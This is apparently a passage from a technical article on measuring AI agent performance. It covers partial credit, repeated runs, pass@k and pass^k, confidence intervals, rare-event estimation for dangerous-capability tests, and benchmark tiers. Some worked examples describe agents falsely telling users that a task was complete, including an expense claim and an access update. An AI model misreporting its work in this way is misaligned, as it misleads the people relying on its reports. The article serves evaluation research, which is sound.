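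The untested label matters because a zero for a step that the agent never reached doesn't measure its ability at that step. Suppose 40 runs each contain a message that changes the rules midway. The agent handles the message in 10 runs, is blocked by it in 10 and fails before it arrives in the other 20. Counting the untested runs as failures gives a success rate of 25%, while leaving them out gives 50%. If the agent would have handled the message in every untested run, the rate over all 40 would be 75%, so we can conclude only that the rate is between 25% and 75%.

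A developer who saw only the 25% might train the agent to watch for messages, even though half the runs failed before a message came. A safety evaluator could make the same mistake with a model that gets stuck before the dangerous part of a task, as Mythos Preview first did on the Cooling Tower range.

The labels can also change the diagnosis. Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest at recovering unstated information and keeping it up to date. Raw scores alone wouldn't support this, because Opus 4.7 earned 50.4% of the credit on tasks that require unstated information and 43.2% on tasks that require following a tutorial. But a task can contain several difficulties, and its score doesn't show which of them led the agent to lose credit. The labels address this, but each one is a judgment about what caused a failure, so a builder who uses them should have two people label the same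 runs independently and report how often they agree.

### What a near miss means

People often read a high partial score as a sign that the agent almost succeeded. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) lets us examine this interpretation because it reports both the share of tests passed and the share of tasks passed. Its benchmark has 82 tasks that a research intern might do, such as reviewing a manuscript or checking a table against experiment logs. The best agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.7, passed 89.7% of the tests and 68.3% of the tasks.

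Across 20 combinations of model and agent software, the gap between the two figures ranged from 19.1 to 35.9 percentage points. The paper's text gives 21.7 as the lower end, but its table contains smaller gaps. On average, failed runs passed between 52% and 66% of their tests, and the failed tasks had six or seven tests each, which suggests that a typical failed run missed two or three. Wang and colleagues instead infer that agents with failed runs solve most of a task and fail a single requirement.

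The gap also depends heavily on the task. The 20 agents passed an average of 45% of the tests on each of two tasks, one about inflated baseline results and the other about data awareness. On the first, nine agents passed every test and the other eleven passed none. On the second, only one agent passed the task, and the other 19 passed about 42% of the tests on average.

A run that fails only one test may still have failed at the main purpose of the task. In one example, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated data, recognizable because the last decimal digits of all the results are identical. Most agents listed smaller problems with reproducibility and overlooked the fabrication. A review that misses the fabrication is of little use to a journal, however many tests it passes.

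When a run fails only one test, that test may itself be wrong. Wang and colleagues avoided model judges to keep the scoring reproducible, but they acknowledge that relying on matching text makes their tests less robust. A correct answer in unexpected words could therefore look like a near miss. Before treating near misses as almost finished work, a builder should read a sample and sort them into runs with a trivial fault, runs with a central fault and runs that a faulty test rejected.

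### Checklists that may abstain

Many existing benchmarks record only whether a run passed. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) describes a way to add partial credit to them. People write one set of general rules for a good checklist. A language model then follows these rules to write a checklist for each task from its instructions and official tests, before seeing any runs. The model must support every item with an exact quotation from the instructions. It produced 713 items for 87 tasks.

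Another model then reads the log of a run and marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". Only the output of tools and the contents of files count as evidence, so an agent earns nothing for claiming success. The score is:

score = items marked yes ÷ (items marked yes + items marked no)

"Abstain" means that the log doesn't contain enough evidence to decide an item, whereas "untested" in OSWorld 2.0 means that the run didn't test the ability. An agent may well have created a file correctly even if the log never shows its contents. Leaving abstentions out of the score avoids counting missing evidence as failure, but it can inflate the score. For example, a run with two items marked yes and eight abstentions scores 1.0. Qin and colleagues therefore report both the score and the share of items the judge could decide.

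The method can show what a failed run lacked. In a task about publishing a software package, one failed run met four of six items. The package's name, version, import and function were right, but the agent hadn't built a file for distribution or started the server.

The checklist was moderately reliable at separating runs that passed the official tests from runs that failed. Qin and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen passing run would score higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The checklist scored 0.689, and a judge that gave each run a single overall mark scored 0.619. The 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 0.118, so the checklist's advantage could be due to chance.

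People judged 96 runs, and the checklist agreed with them on which of two runs had made more progress in 73.0% of the pairs that could be compared. The overall judge agreed in 61.3%. Repeating the procedure gave very similar scores, but replacing the judge with a different model produced a rank correlation of only 0.615. Qin and colleagues also replaced the decisive evidence for 218 items with plausible but wrong values. The judge no longer answered "yes" in 78.1% of these cases.

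Some of the weakness comes from the logs. People who read only the logs rated progress at 8.86 out of 10 for passing runs and 7.88 for failing runs, so they too had trouble telling them apart. The problem was worst on SWE-bench Verified, where the judge abstained on 42.1% of items. Of 74 pairs with one resolved and one unresolved problem, 58 had equal scores. A checklist made from the problem description can't show where a run failed if only the hidden tests expose the failure.

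*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) defines over 2,800 subgoals for more than 300 desktop tasks, based on over 67,000 human annotations. Many subgoals depend on earlier ones. Model judges assess them throughout the run, and the results separate mistakes such as misplaced clicks from actions that serve no subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this benchmark and 83.4% on OSWorld. One possible reason for the lower score is that agents reached some correct end states by routes that the subgoals didn't include.

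### Faults of the model and faults of the software around it

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that shows the model its surroundings, carries out its actions and determines when the run ends. Fixing a failure may therefore require a better model, a repaired harness or a different pairing of the two. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *When Agents Fail* (2026), using 52,168 runs on six benchmarks. Most of the runs came from four models, each tested in the same four harnesses.

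One way to start is to sort failed runs into three groups. Some runs end abnormally, for example in a timeout, which points to problems with time limits or recovery from errors. Others end normally but leave nothing the scorer can read, for example because the patch is missing, which points to a problem with how the agent submits its work. The rest are "clean runs", which end normally with work the scorer can read but don't solve the task. These point to problems with planning or the actions themselves.

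Holding the model fixed and changing the harness then shows how much the pairing matters. On a set of 45 programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved more than MiniMax M3 in the Codex harness (36.1% against 30.6%), but far fewer in the OpenCode harness (32.2% against 62.8%). Neither the model nor the harness alone accounts for such a reversal. Zhang and colleagues calculate the part that belongs to the pairing from the rates of clean runs:

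pairing effect = rate for the pair − model's average − harness's average + overall average

Kimi K2.7 in the Codex harness had a pairing effect of −17.6 points on the programming tasks and +14.4 on a long-context planning benchmark. The effect averaged +0.1 over all six benchmarks. A developer who looked only at the average would see no problem with this pairing.

Clean runs can also be useless. The following results are for Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that spans several simulated days:

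| Harness | Clean runs | Mean score out of 100 | Runs with a missing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 | 0% |
| DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 | 0% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 12.0 | 6.8% |
| Pi | 99.3% | 11.9 | 40.5% |

The two harnesses whose runs were almost all clean had by far the lowest scores. Zhang and colleagues suspected a specific fault, in which the model states an action in its reasoning but its reply contains neither the action nor any text. This fault occurred only in those two harnesses, but it explained very little of the 58-point gap in scores. Within each of the two, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others.

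Comparing harnesses therefore reliably showed that the pairing mattered, but it didn't show why. The comparison within each harness ruled out the obvious explanation, and a developer who had looked only at the table would probably have fixed the wrong thing.

### Identifying the decisive error

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, and labels for them can be too broad to help. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour of four models, including itself, and people then verified the labels. One label, for a final state that doesn't exactly meet the requirements, applied to 85% of GPT-5.5's runs. GPT-5.5 failed 87% of the tasks, so this label adds little beyond the fact that a run failed. Labels whose frequency differs between agents are more informative. For example, GPT-5.5 misread the screen in 20% of its runs, and MiniMax M3 did so in 61%.

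The developer needs the decisive error, the one that cost the agent the pass. Finding it means asking what would have happened without it. If the benchmark can restore the environment to its state at any turn, the developer can restart the agent from there with and without a correction:

effect of correcting a turn = pass rate after the corrected turn − pass rate after the original turn

In the first run of the expense claim, the agent asked the wrong colleague for approval on turn 22. On turn 25, it told the employee that the claim was submitted, although the system displayed a notice that it wasn't. Suppose the agent passes nine times out of ten when the developer corrects turn 22, and two times out of ten when the original request stands. The effect of the correction is the difference between the two pass rates, 0.7. Now suppose the developer leaves turn 22 alone and has the agent read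 the notice on turn 25 instead of making the false report, and the agent passes eight times out of ten. It never passes after the original turn 25, because it stops there, so the effect of this correction is 0.8.

Both errors are decisive. The earlier one caused the trouble, but the later one has the larger effect. An evaluator who looks only for the first mistake would miss the chance to recover. That chance may matter a lot on long tasks, since the agents in OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

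In a run of hundreds of steps, testing every step would take too many runs. The developer can instead restart the agent from the middle of the run and see whether it still passes about as often as from the beginning. If it does, the error came later; otherwise, it came earlier. Repeating this on the remaining half narrows a run of 493 steps to a single step with about nine restart points, each of which needs several runs. The search works best when one error causes a sharp drop in the pass rate. If several small errors each lower the chance of a pass, the search may stop at any of them.

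The decisive error may differ between runs, even on the same task. In a purchase-order task from OSWorld 2.0, messages change the spending rules while the agent is filling in a workbook. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the row intact but missed an approval that arrived late. The fix that one run needed would not have corrected the other.

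## Running each task often enough

An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, even when the model and the software stay the same. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can lead to different actions later. A pass rate from one run per task therefore depends partly on luck, and it can't show whether the agent would pass the same task again.

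### How much identical runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that the pass rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. An apparent improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

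*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested six configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It found that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs per task, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. Detecting half the gain takes four times as many runs because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

Scores on a single task can vary much more from run to run. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 in its first two runs and 0.70 in its third. A single run of each could make either model look far better than the other.

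Other agents are much more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer, one agent attempted 50 tasks five times each. It passed 42 tasks every time, failed six every time and varied on only two. A builder can find out how much an agent's results vary by running a sample of tasks a few times before choosing the number of runs.

### Passing at least once and passing every time

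Repeated runs allow two further measures. The chance that at least one of *k* runs passes is pass@k, and the chance that all *k* pass is pass^k, which τ-bench introduced. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and passes *c* times, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The formulas need at least *k* runs of each task.

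Suppose an agent passes the expense claim in 6 of 8 runs, and *k* is 2. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight runs. Both runs pass in 15 of these pairs, one passes in 12, and neither passes in 1. So pass@2 is 27 ÷ 28, or 96%, and pass^2 is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%.

A common shortcut for pass^2 is to square the observed pass rate, which gives 0.75², or 56%. This plug-in estimate is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the square more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. Counting pairs gives the right answer on average if the runs are independent.

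For a whole benchmark, the builder calculates the measure for each task and then averages the results. Suppose an agent always passes one task and passes another half the time. Its average pass rate is 75%, but its average chance of passing a task twice is (1 + 0.25) ÷ 2, or 62.5%. Squaring the overall 75% would give about 56% and make the agent look less reliable than it is.

Pass@k suits a user who can retry and recognise a correct result, such as a programmer with good tests. It also suits a safety evaluator, since an attacker may need only one success. It is a poor guide when nobody can tell which attempt worked, or when a failed attempt does damage, for example by paying the wrong amount. Someone who gives the agent the same kind of job every day needs pass^k.

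### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* applies both measures to Thinkingbox, its benchmark of tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each of 18 models attempted all 507 tasks 20 times. A run passes only if the final records match the expected ones, and 30 tasks also set a requirement for the agent's last message. Five of the models had these results:

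| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |

The published pass^20 for Qwen3.8-27B is 10.9%, higher than the figure in the table, because it is a plug-in estimate, which raises each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 passes in 20 runs adds 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a task, to that estimate, while the table counts only tasks that passed all 20 runs. The published figure for Opus 5 equals the plain count, so the table uses counts for every model.

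Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 241 tasks, failed all 20 on 106, and had mixed results on only 160. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would pass all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks (0.665²⁰), less than one task in the whole benchmark, and would almost certainly pass every task at least once. Its success is instead concentrated in tasks that it nearly always solves. Qwen3.8-27B had mixed results on 415 tasks and passed 54% of its runs on those tasks.

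Tasks that Opus 5 never passed account for 62% of its failed runs, so its developer should first find out whether those tasks are broken or need something the model can't do. Qwen3.8-27B can already solve most of the tasks, so its developer needs to make it solve them consistently.

The average pass rate also doesn't show how consistent a model is, which matters to buyers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are about one point apart on a single run, but Opus 5 succeeded on every run for nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.4 passed more tasks at least once, which makes it the better choice for someone who can check the results and retry.

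Some of the variation between runs may come from the benchmark. The simulated customer words its replies differently each time. In an audit of 19,390 replies, two model judges found unsupported or contradictory claims in 6.3%, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these findings. The benchmark also counts technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed runs. If such errors affected 1% of runs at random, a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only 82% of tasks.

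### How the Thinkingbox runs failed

The researchers gave each failed run one of four labels. They checked the labels in the order below and used the first that applied.

| Label | What happened | Average of 14 models | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | The agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or a failed search | 79.9% | 96.4% | 78.6% |
| No state-changing action | The agent looked things up but never made the required change | 2.9% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
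| Incomplete user resolution | The agent ended with an incomplete or contradictory reply | 7.0% | 0.8% | 16.1% |
| Wrong state update | The agent made a change that left the records wrong | 10.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

In one run labeled "tool usage", a bank employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to edit. The system rejected the change because the employee already had access. The agent should have removed the old access before granting the new one, but it told the employee that the update was complete. In a run labeled "wrong state update", every tool call worked, but the agent gave an insurance customer a third payment extension right after reading that the customer had already received the maximum of two.

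The order of the labels inflates the "tool usage" share, because a run that mishandles a tool error and later updates the wrong record counts only under "tool usage".

Most failures would have looked like finished work to a less thorough checker. Of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 81% ended normally after the agent had changed at least one record. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error.

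### What a few runs can establish

Running each task 20 times is too expensive for many evaluations. Suppose an agent passes 3 runs out of 10, as Mythos Preview did on one of AISI's cyber ranges. A standard 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the agent would pass three or more of the 10 runs only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, it would pass three or fewer equally rarely. With 30 passes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to between 21% and 40%.

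If every run fails, only an upper limit is of interest. The 3 ÷ *n* rule for near-misses approximates it, and the exact formula is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ *n*)

Ten failures in ten runs put the upper limit on an agent's true pass rate at about 26%, because an agent with that rate would fail ten times in a row 5% of the time. Twenty failures in twenty runs lower the limit to 14%. Likewise, an agent that passes a task 20 times out of 20 may have a true pass rate as low as 86%. Opus 5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks that it passed every time.

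### Why intervals must resample whole tasks

The interval for a whole benchmark has to allow for two kinds of chance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an evaluation as drawing a task from all the tasks of interest and then drawing attempts at that task. Twenty runs of one task give a lot of information about that task but very little about the others. UK AISI warns that evaluators often overlook this nested structure. The uncertainty of the average pass rate is:

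standard error² = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

The variance of a benchmark's average score comes partly from differences between tasks and partly from differences between runs of the same task. For a task with true pass rate *θ*, the variance between runs is *θ*(1 − *θ*). Running each task more times reduces only the second part's contribution, while adding more tasks reduces both.

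A simple way to calculate the interval is a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. For Thinkingbox, each round draws 507 tasks at random from the 507, allowing repeats, and calculates the average pass rate using all 20 results for each task drawn. The interval is the middle 95% of the averages from many rounds. For Opus 5, it goes from 62.8% to 70.2%. Treating the 10,140 runs as independent would give 65.6% to 67.4%, which is too narrow by a factor of about four.

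The formula also shows that the extra runs helped little here. With one run per task, the standard error for Opus 5 would have been about 2.1 points, and 20 runs per task reduced it only to 1.9. For Qwen3.8-27B, whose results varied more within tasks, it fell from about 2.2 to 1.6. A builder who wants a more precise average pass rate for this kind of work should usually add tasks before adding runs, though pass@k and pass^k still require repeated runs.

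Repeated runs help much more when the question is only about the tasks in the benchmark, such as whether a new version of an agent does better on the same 500 programming problems. The choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty, so the only uncertainty left comes from variation between runs of the same task. In either case, cost limits the number of repeats. The researchers estimate that the full set of Thinkingbox runs cost $870 for GPT-5.4, $3,206 for Opus 5 and $36,803 for o3-pro.

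### When partial credit saves runs

The number of runs needed to estimate an average score depends on how much the score varies:

runs needed = variance of the score ÷ (desired standard error)²

For a given average, a pass-or-fail score has the highest variance of any score between 0 and 1. Partial credit usually varies less, but how much less depends on how often the checks pass or fail together. If an agent meets each of ten checks half the time and the checks are independent, its partial score has a tenth of the variance of a pass-or-fail score with the same average, so a tenth as many runs will estimate the average equally precisely. If the ten checks always pass or fail together, partial credit requires just as many runs as pass-or-fail scoring.

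Estimating partial credit precisely does not give a precise estimate of the pass rate, so the saving in runs is mainly useful to a developer who wants to know whether a change helped. Suppose a change raises the success rate on one check from 50% to 90%. The table shows how many runs of each version the developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

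| The other nine checks | Runs needed with the pass rate | Runs needed with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Always pass | about 17 | about 17 |
| Each pass half the time, independently | about 35,000 | about 240 |

In the first row, partial credit varies less than the pass rate, but it also improves less, by the same factor. In the second row, almost no run passes before or after the change, so only partial credit can detect the change with a realistic number of runs.

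### Estimating success that is too rare to observe

For a dangerous task, even a success rate of 1 in 1,000 may matter. An evaluator would need 1,000 full runs on average to see one success, and about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods that need far fewer runs.

The milestone method is for tasks with steps in a fixed order. The evaluator starts new runs at each milestone, with the earlier work already done, and multiplies the success rates for each stage to estimate the chance of finishing the whole task.

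Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so it finishes 0.25% of runs. In 100 full runs, only about five would get past the first milestone, and probably none would finish. If the evaluator instead starts 100 runs at the beginning and another 100 at the first milestone, there should be about five successes at each milestone. Multiplying the two pass rates gives an estimate of the end-to-end rate with about a tenth of the variance of an estimate from 100 full runs.

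Phuong and colleagues designed their other method, expert best-of-N, for milestones that the agent never passes. At each step, the model proposes several actions, and software sorts them by the probability the model assigns them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. If the expert picks number *i*, the step gets a probability of 1 ÷ (*i* × (*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Multiplying these values over all the steps gives the estimated chance that the agent would finish without help.

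Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten tasks that agents solved often enough for them to measure the success rate directly. The agents used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, and the tasks involved programming, calculations and puzzles. For each task, the researchers made 100 full runs and 100 runs from each milestone. They scored the full runs in two ways, one requiring every milestone in order and the other requiring only the right final answer. Five of the ten tasks had these results:

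| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert estimate | Measured: every milestone in order | Measured: right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 95.2% (96.6%) | 0.4% | 96% | 96% |
| Calculate a volume of freon | 55.6% (64.9%) | 0.2% | 58% | 91% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 39.2% (47.7%) | 0.4% | 46% | 79% |
| Debug a program and use its output | 36.4% (45.2%) | 5.0% | 30% | 40% |
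| Modify a script, run it, modify it again | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% | 1% | 3% |

The milestone method worked well when a success had to include every milestone. Only one of the ten measured rates fell outside the method's 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, all ten estimates were too low, and seven measured rates were above the interval's upper limit. Two of those seven were above it by less than two points, which could be chance because the measured rates also come from just 100 runs, but the other five gaps are too large to be chance.

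The milestone estimates were too low because agents can reach the right answer without passing every milestone in the expected order, and the method leaves those successes out. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depend on one another, and they expect larger errors on open-ended work. For example, an agent fixing a large program can often repair the faults in any order.

The expert method did much worse. Its estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the measured rates. Even if nearly every action the model proposes would work, the method assigns the step a probability of at most 1/2, so eight easy steps give an estimate of at most 0.4%. The method produced that estimate for the doubling task that the agent solved 96% of the time. No conversion table can correct this, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can give it the same score as a hard one.

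In a safety evaluation, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make a capable agent look harmless. The milestone method is still useful for tasks with only one route, but the evaluator has to show that no other route exists.

### From one attempt to many

Even a sound estimate for one attempt doesn't establish how likely an attacker is to succeed after many. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated that likelihood for one of the original tests by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. The original study had estimated the chance of success in one complete attempt at less than 1 in 2,700.

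Forty failures are compatible with a success rate of nearly 9% at each milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row to finish, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 185 tries, where a try is one attempt at one milestone. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for no more than 10 tries. Both results have 97.5% confidence.

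These limits assume that the milestones are the only route, that the agent doesn't improve between tries, and that it does no better in real use than from the prepared starting states. The test runs can't confirm any of these assumptions, and the results of Højmark and colleagues give reason to doubt the first.

### Newer approaches

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing methods from the simulation of rare physical events. One is weighted ensemble sampling, in which the evaluator runs many attempts side by side and copies those that have got furthest. Each copy carries a share of the original's weight, so the copying doesn't inflate the final estimate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often a model gives rare responses, such as unsafe ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*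 (2026) uses a related method, adaptive multilevel splitting, and reports fewer estimates of zero.

Both papers study rare model responses, not agents finishing long tasks. An evaluator who copied an agent's run halfway through would also have to copy its files, accounts and databases. Benchmarks that can save and restore their environments could do this, but each run would cost more.

Another approach is to take the highest partial score in *k* runs of each task and average it over the tasks, as Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) do in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*. This extends pass@k to agents that rarely finish a task. *cua-speedrun*, the speed test of computer-use agents, reports a best partial score over five runs of 91.6% and a pass@5 of 88.0%.

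Best progress can show that an agent is able to get far into a task, but not how often it does. Three runs that score 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 have a higher best score than three that each score 0.7, but a lower average. Best progress also doesn't estimate the chance of success, since an agent can get far in every run and still fail at the same step each time. In addition, the highest of several scores is often one that a judge set too high. Chong and colleagues run their model judge several times and take a majority vote, which reduces random errors but not errors that the judge makes every time.

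## Comparing agents when nearly all fail or nearly all pass

Running each task many times makes a pass rate more precise but may still not show which of two agents is better. On a very hard benchmark all agents score close to zero, and on a very easy one they all score close to 100%, so the gaps between them are too small to detect. Statisticians call these floor and ceiling effects.

### Why the middle of the range separates agents best

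In a standard model of test results, each agent has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *β*. Together they determine the chance of a pass, *p*:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *β*

If ability is measured as the natural logarithm of the odds of passing, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), a small gain in ability raises the pass rate *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times the gain. That factor is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, but only about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. Random error in the pass rate also shrinks near 0% and 100%, but only in proportion to the square root of that factor, so a given difference in ability is harder to detect there.

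The table shows how many runs of each agent a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. In every row, the better agent's odds of passing are twice those of the weaker one. The calculation treats all runs as independent attempts at equally hard tasks.

| Weaker agent's pass rate | Better agent's pass rate | Runs needed of each agent |
|---|---|---|
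| 1% | 2% | about 2,400 |
| 5% | 10% | about 490 |
| 50% | 67% | about 130 |
| 90% | 95% | about 490 |
| 98% | 99% | about 2,400 |

Faulty checks also do the most harm when pass rates are close to 0% or 100%. Undeserved passes can account for most of the few passes near 0%, and broken tasks can cause most of the few failures near 100%.

When nearly all agents fail, a benchmark's builder can add easier tasks, start runs from a later milestone or give partial credit. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, four models with pass rates below 4% scored above 30% with partial credit. When nearly all agents pass, the builder can write harder tasks, tighten the checks or give credit for something that the pass rate doesn't measure, such as speed.

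Requiring several passes in a row also widens the gap in scores between agents that pass nearly every run, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to detect a difference. Agents that pass 98% and 99% of single runs would pass 20 in a row 67% and 82% of the time. Detecting that gap takes about 130 sets of 20 runs, or 2,600 runs of each agent, slightly more than comparing single runs directly.

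### Tiers instead of ranks

When a benchmark stops separating the best models, developers usually replace it with a harder version. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that the problem is often the scoring rather than the tasks. They examined 57 model cards (the documents labs publish with new models) from seven labs. Only a third of the agent results in a card were comparable with those of the same lab's previous flagship model. The last flagship card to report SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026, when the top ten agents still failed at least a fifth of the tasks.

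Dong and colleagues re-scored published runs and sorted the agents into tiers to see which ones these benchmarks could still distinguish. The best agent starts the first tier. Going down the ranking, each agent joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts a new one. The test compares agents on the same tasks and corrects for the number of comparisons, so the chance of creating any false tier is about 5%.

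In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. By September 2026, the top ten were within 3.6 points of each other and formed a single tier. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed a single tier, and the seven agents on OSWorld-Verified with per-task results formed two. On all three leaderboards, no agent was significantly better than the one directly below it.

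Two agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good. On SWE-bench Verified, the test can reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more, and the largest gap between neighbours in the top ten is 1.4 points. The bottom agent in one tier may also be indistinguishable from the top agent in the next, because the method compares each agent only with its tier's leader. Tiers are still less misleading than ranks, which imply that every difference in position is real.

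Errors in the benchmark's tests are also larger than the gaps between neighbouring agents. The strengthened tests from SWE-ABS reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, while neighbours are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. After Dong and colleagues corrected the results, the top tier shrank from 23 of the top 30 agents to five. Of the 18 pairs of neighbours with different scores, eight swapped places, but deleting the same share of passes at random caused about as many swaps. Better tests therefore identified a leading group, but the order of neighbours still reflected chance.

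### When the score stops at the reference solution

A pass-or-fail score gives only one bit of information per task, and the SWE-bench results show that a few hundred such scores can be too coarse to separate closely ranked agents. The other fault that Dong and colleagues found is that these scores are capped. Many checks compare the agent's work with a reference, such as an expert's solution, and an agent that far exceeds the reference scores the same as one that barely reaches it.

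They measured the effect on five benchmarks with published continuous results for every run. They scored the same runs in three ways: as pass or fail, with partial credit up to the reference, and with extra credit for results better than the reference.

| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Tiers with pass or fail | Tiers with credit up to the reference | Tiers with credit beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
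| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up real software) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| AlgoTune (speeding up numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The tier counts cover the top ten models, except on SWE-fficiency, which had seven.

ALE-Bench shows the cap most clearly. Its official measure, performance in 40 contests, separates the top ten models into three tiers. When a pass means matching the median human contestant, five models pass 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten form one tier. Partial credit for approaching the median doesn't separate the leading models, because they nearly always reach it. Extra credit for exceeding the median restores the three tiers, although with only 40 problems the evidence is solid for only two tiers.

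On SWE-fficiency, giving credit for results below the reference helped most in separating the models. The benchmark's official score did worst, placing them all in a single tier, because it uses a harmonic mean, which the lowest results dominate. On MLE-bench, a plain pass already separated the models well, and extreme values in some competition metrics blurred the finer scores. Benchmark builders should therefore check where the runs fall before choosing which kind of credit to add.

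A pass threshold separates models within one range of ability, and raising it only shifts that range. When Dong and colleagues required models on ALE-Bench to match the contest winner, the newer top ten split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every problem. A threshold chosen to separate those older models put the newer top ten in one tier. The comparison used the same problems for both thresholds, whereas a new version of a benchmark normally adds tasks as well.

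### A score with room above the reference

Dong and colleagues propose a score with two parts. A gate *G* is 1 if the work is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. A quantity *J*, such as running time, then determines how much credit acceptable work earns:

score = *G* × min(3, max(0, ln(*J* ÷ *J*₀) ÷ ln(*J*₁ ÷ *J*₀)))

The baseline *J*₀ earns 0, and the reference *J*₁ earns 1. The score can't fall below 0 or rise above 3. Suppose a database query takes 60 seconds before the agent starts, and an expert's version takes 15.

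| The agent's query | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 30 seconds | ln(30/60) ÷ ln(15/60) | 0.50 |
| Correct, 15 seconds | ln(15/60) ÷ ln(15/60) | 1.00 |
| Correct, 5 seconds | ln(5/60) ÷ ln(15/60) | 1.79 |
| Correct, half a second | 3.45, above the limit | 3.00 |
| Wrong rows, 1 second | the gate is 0 | 0.00 |

Each halving of the running time adds 0.5 in this example, whether it takes the query from 60 seconds to 30 or from 10 to 5. The logarithm follows from requiring that the score not depend on the unit of measurement and that successive improvements add up. The logarithm also keeps a few tasks from dominating the total. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of all credit with a linear score and 11% with a logarithmic one.

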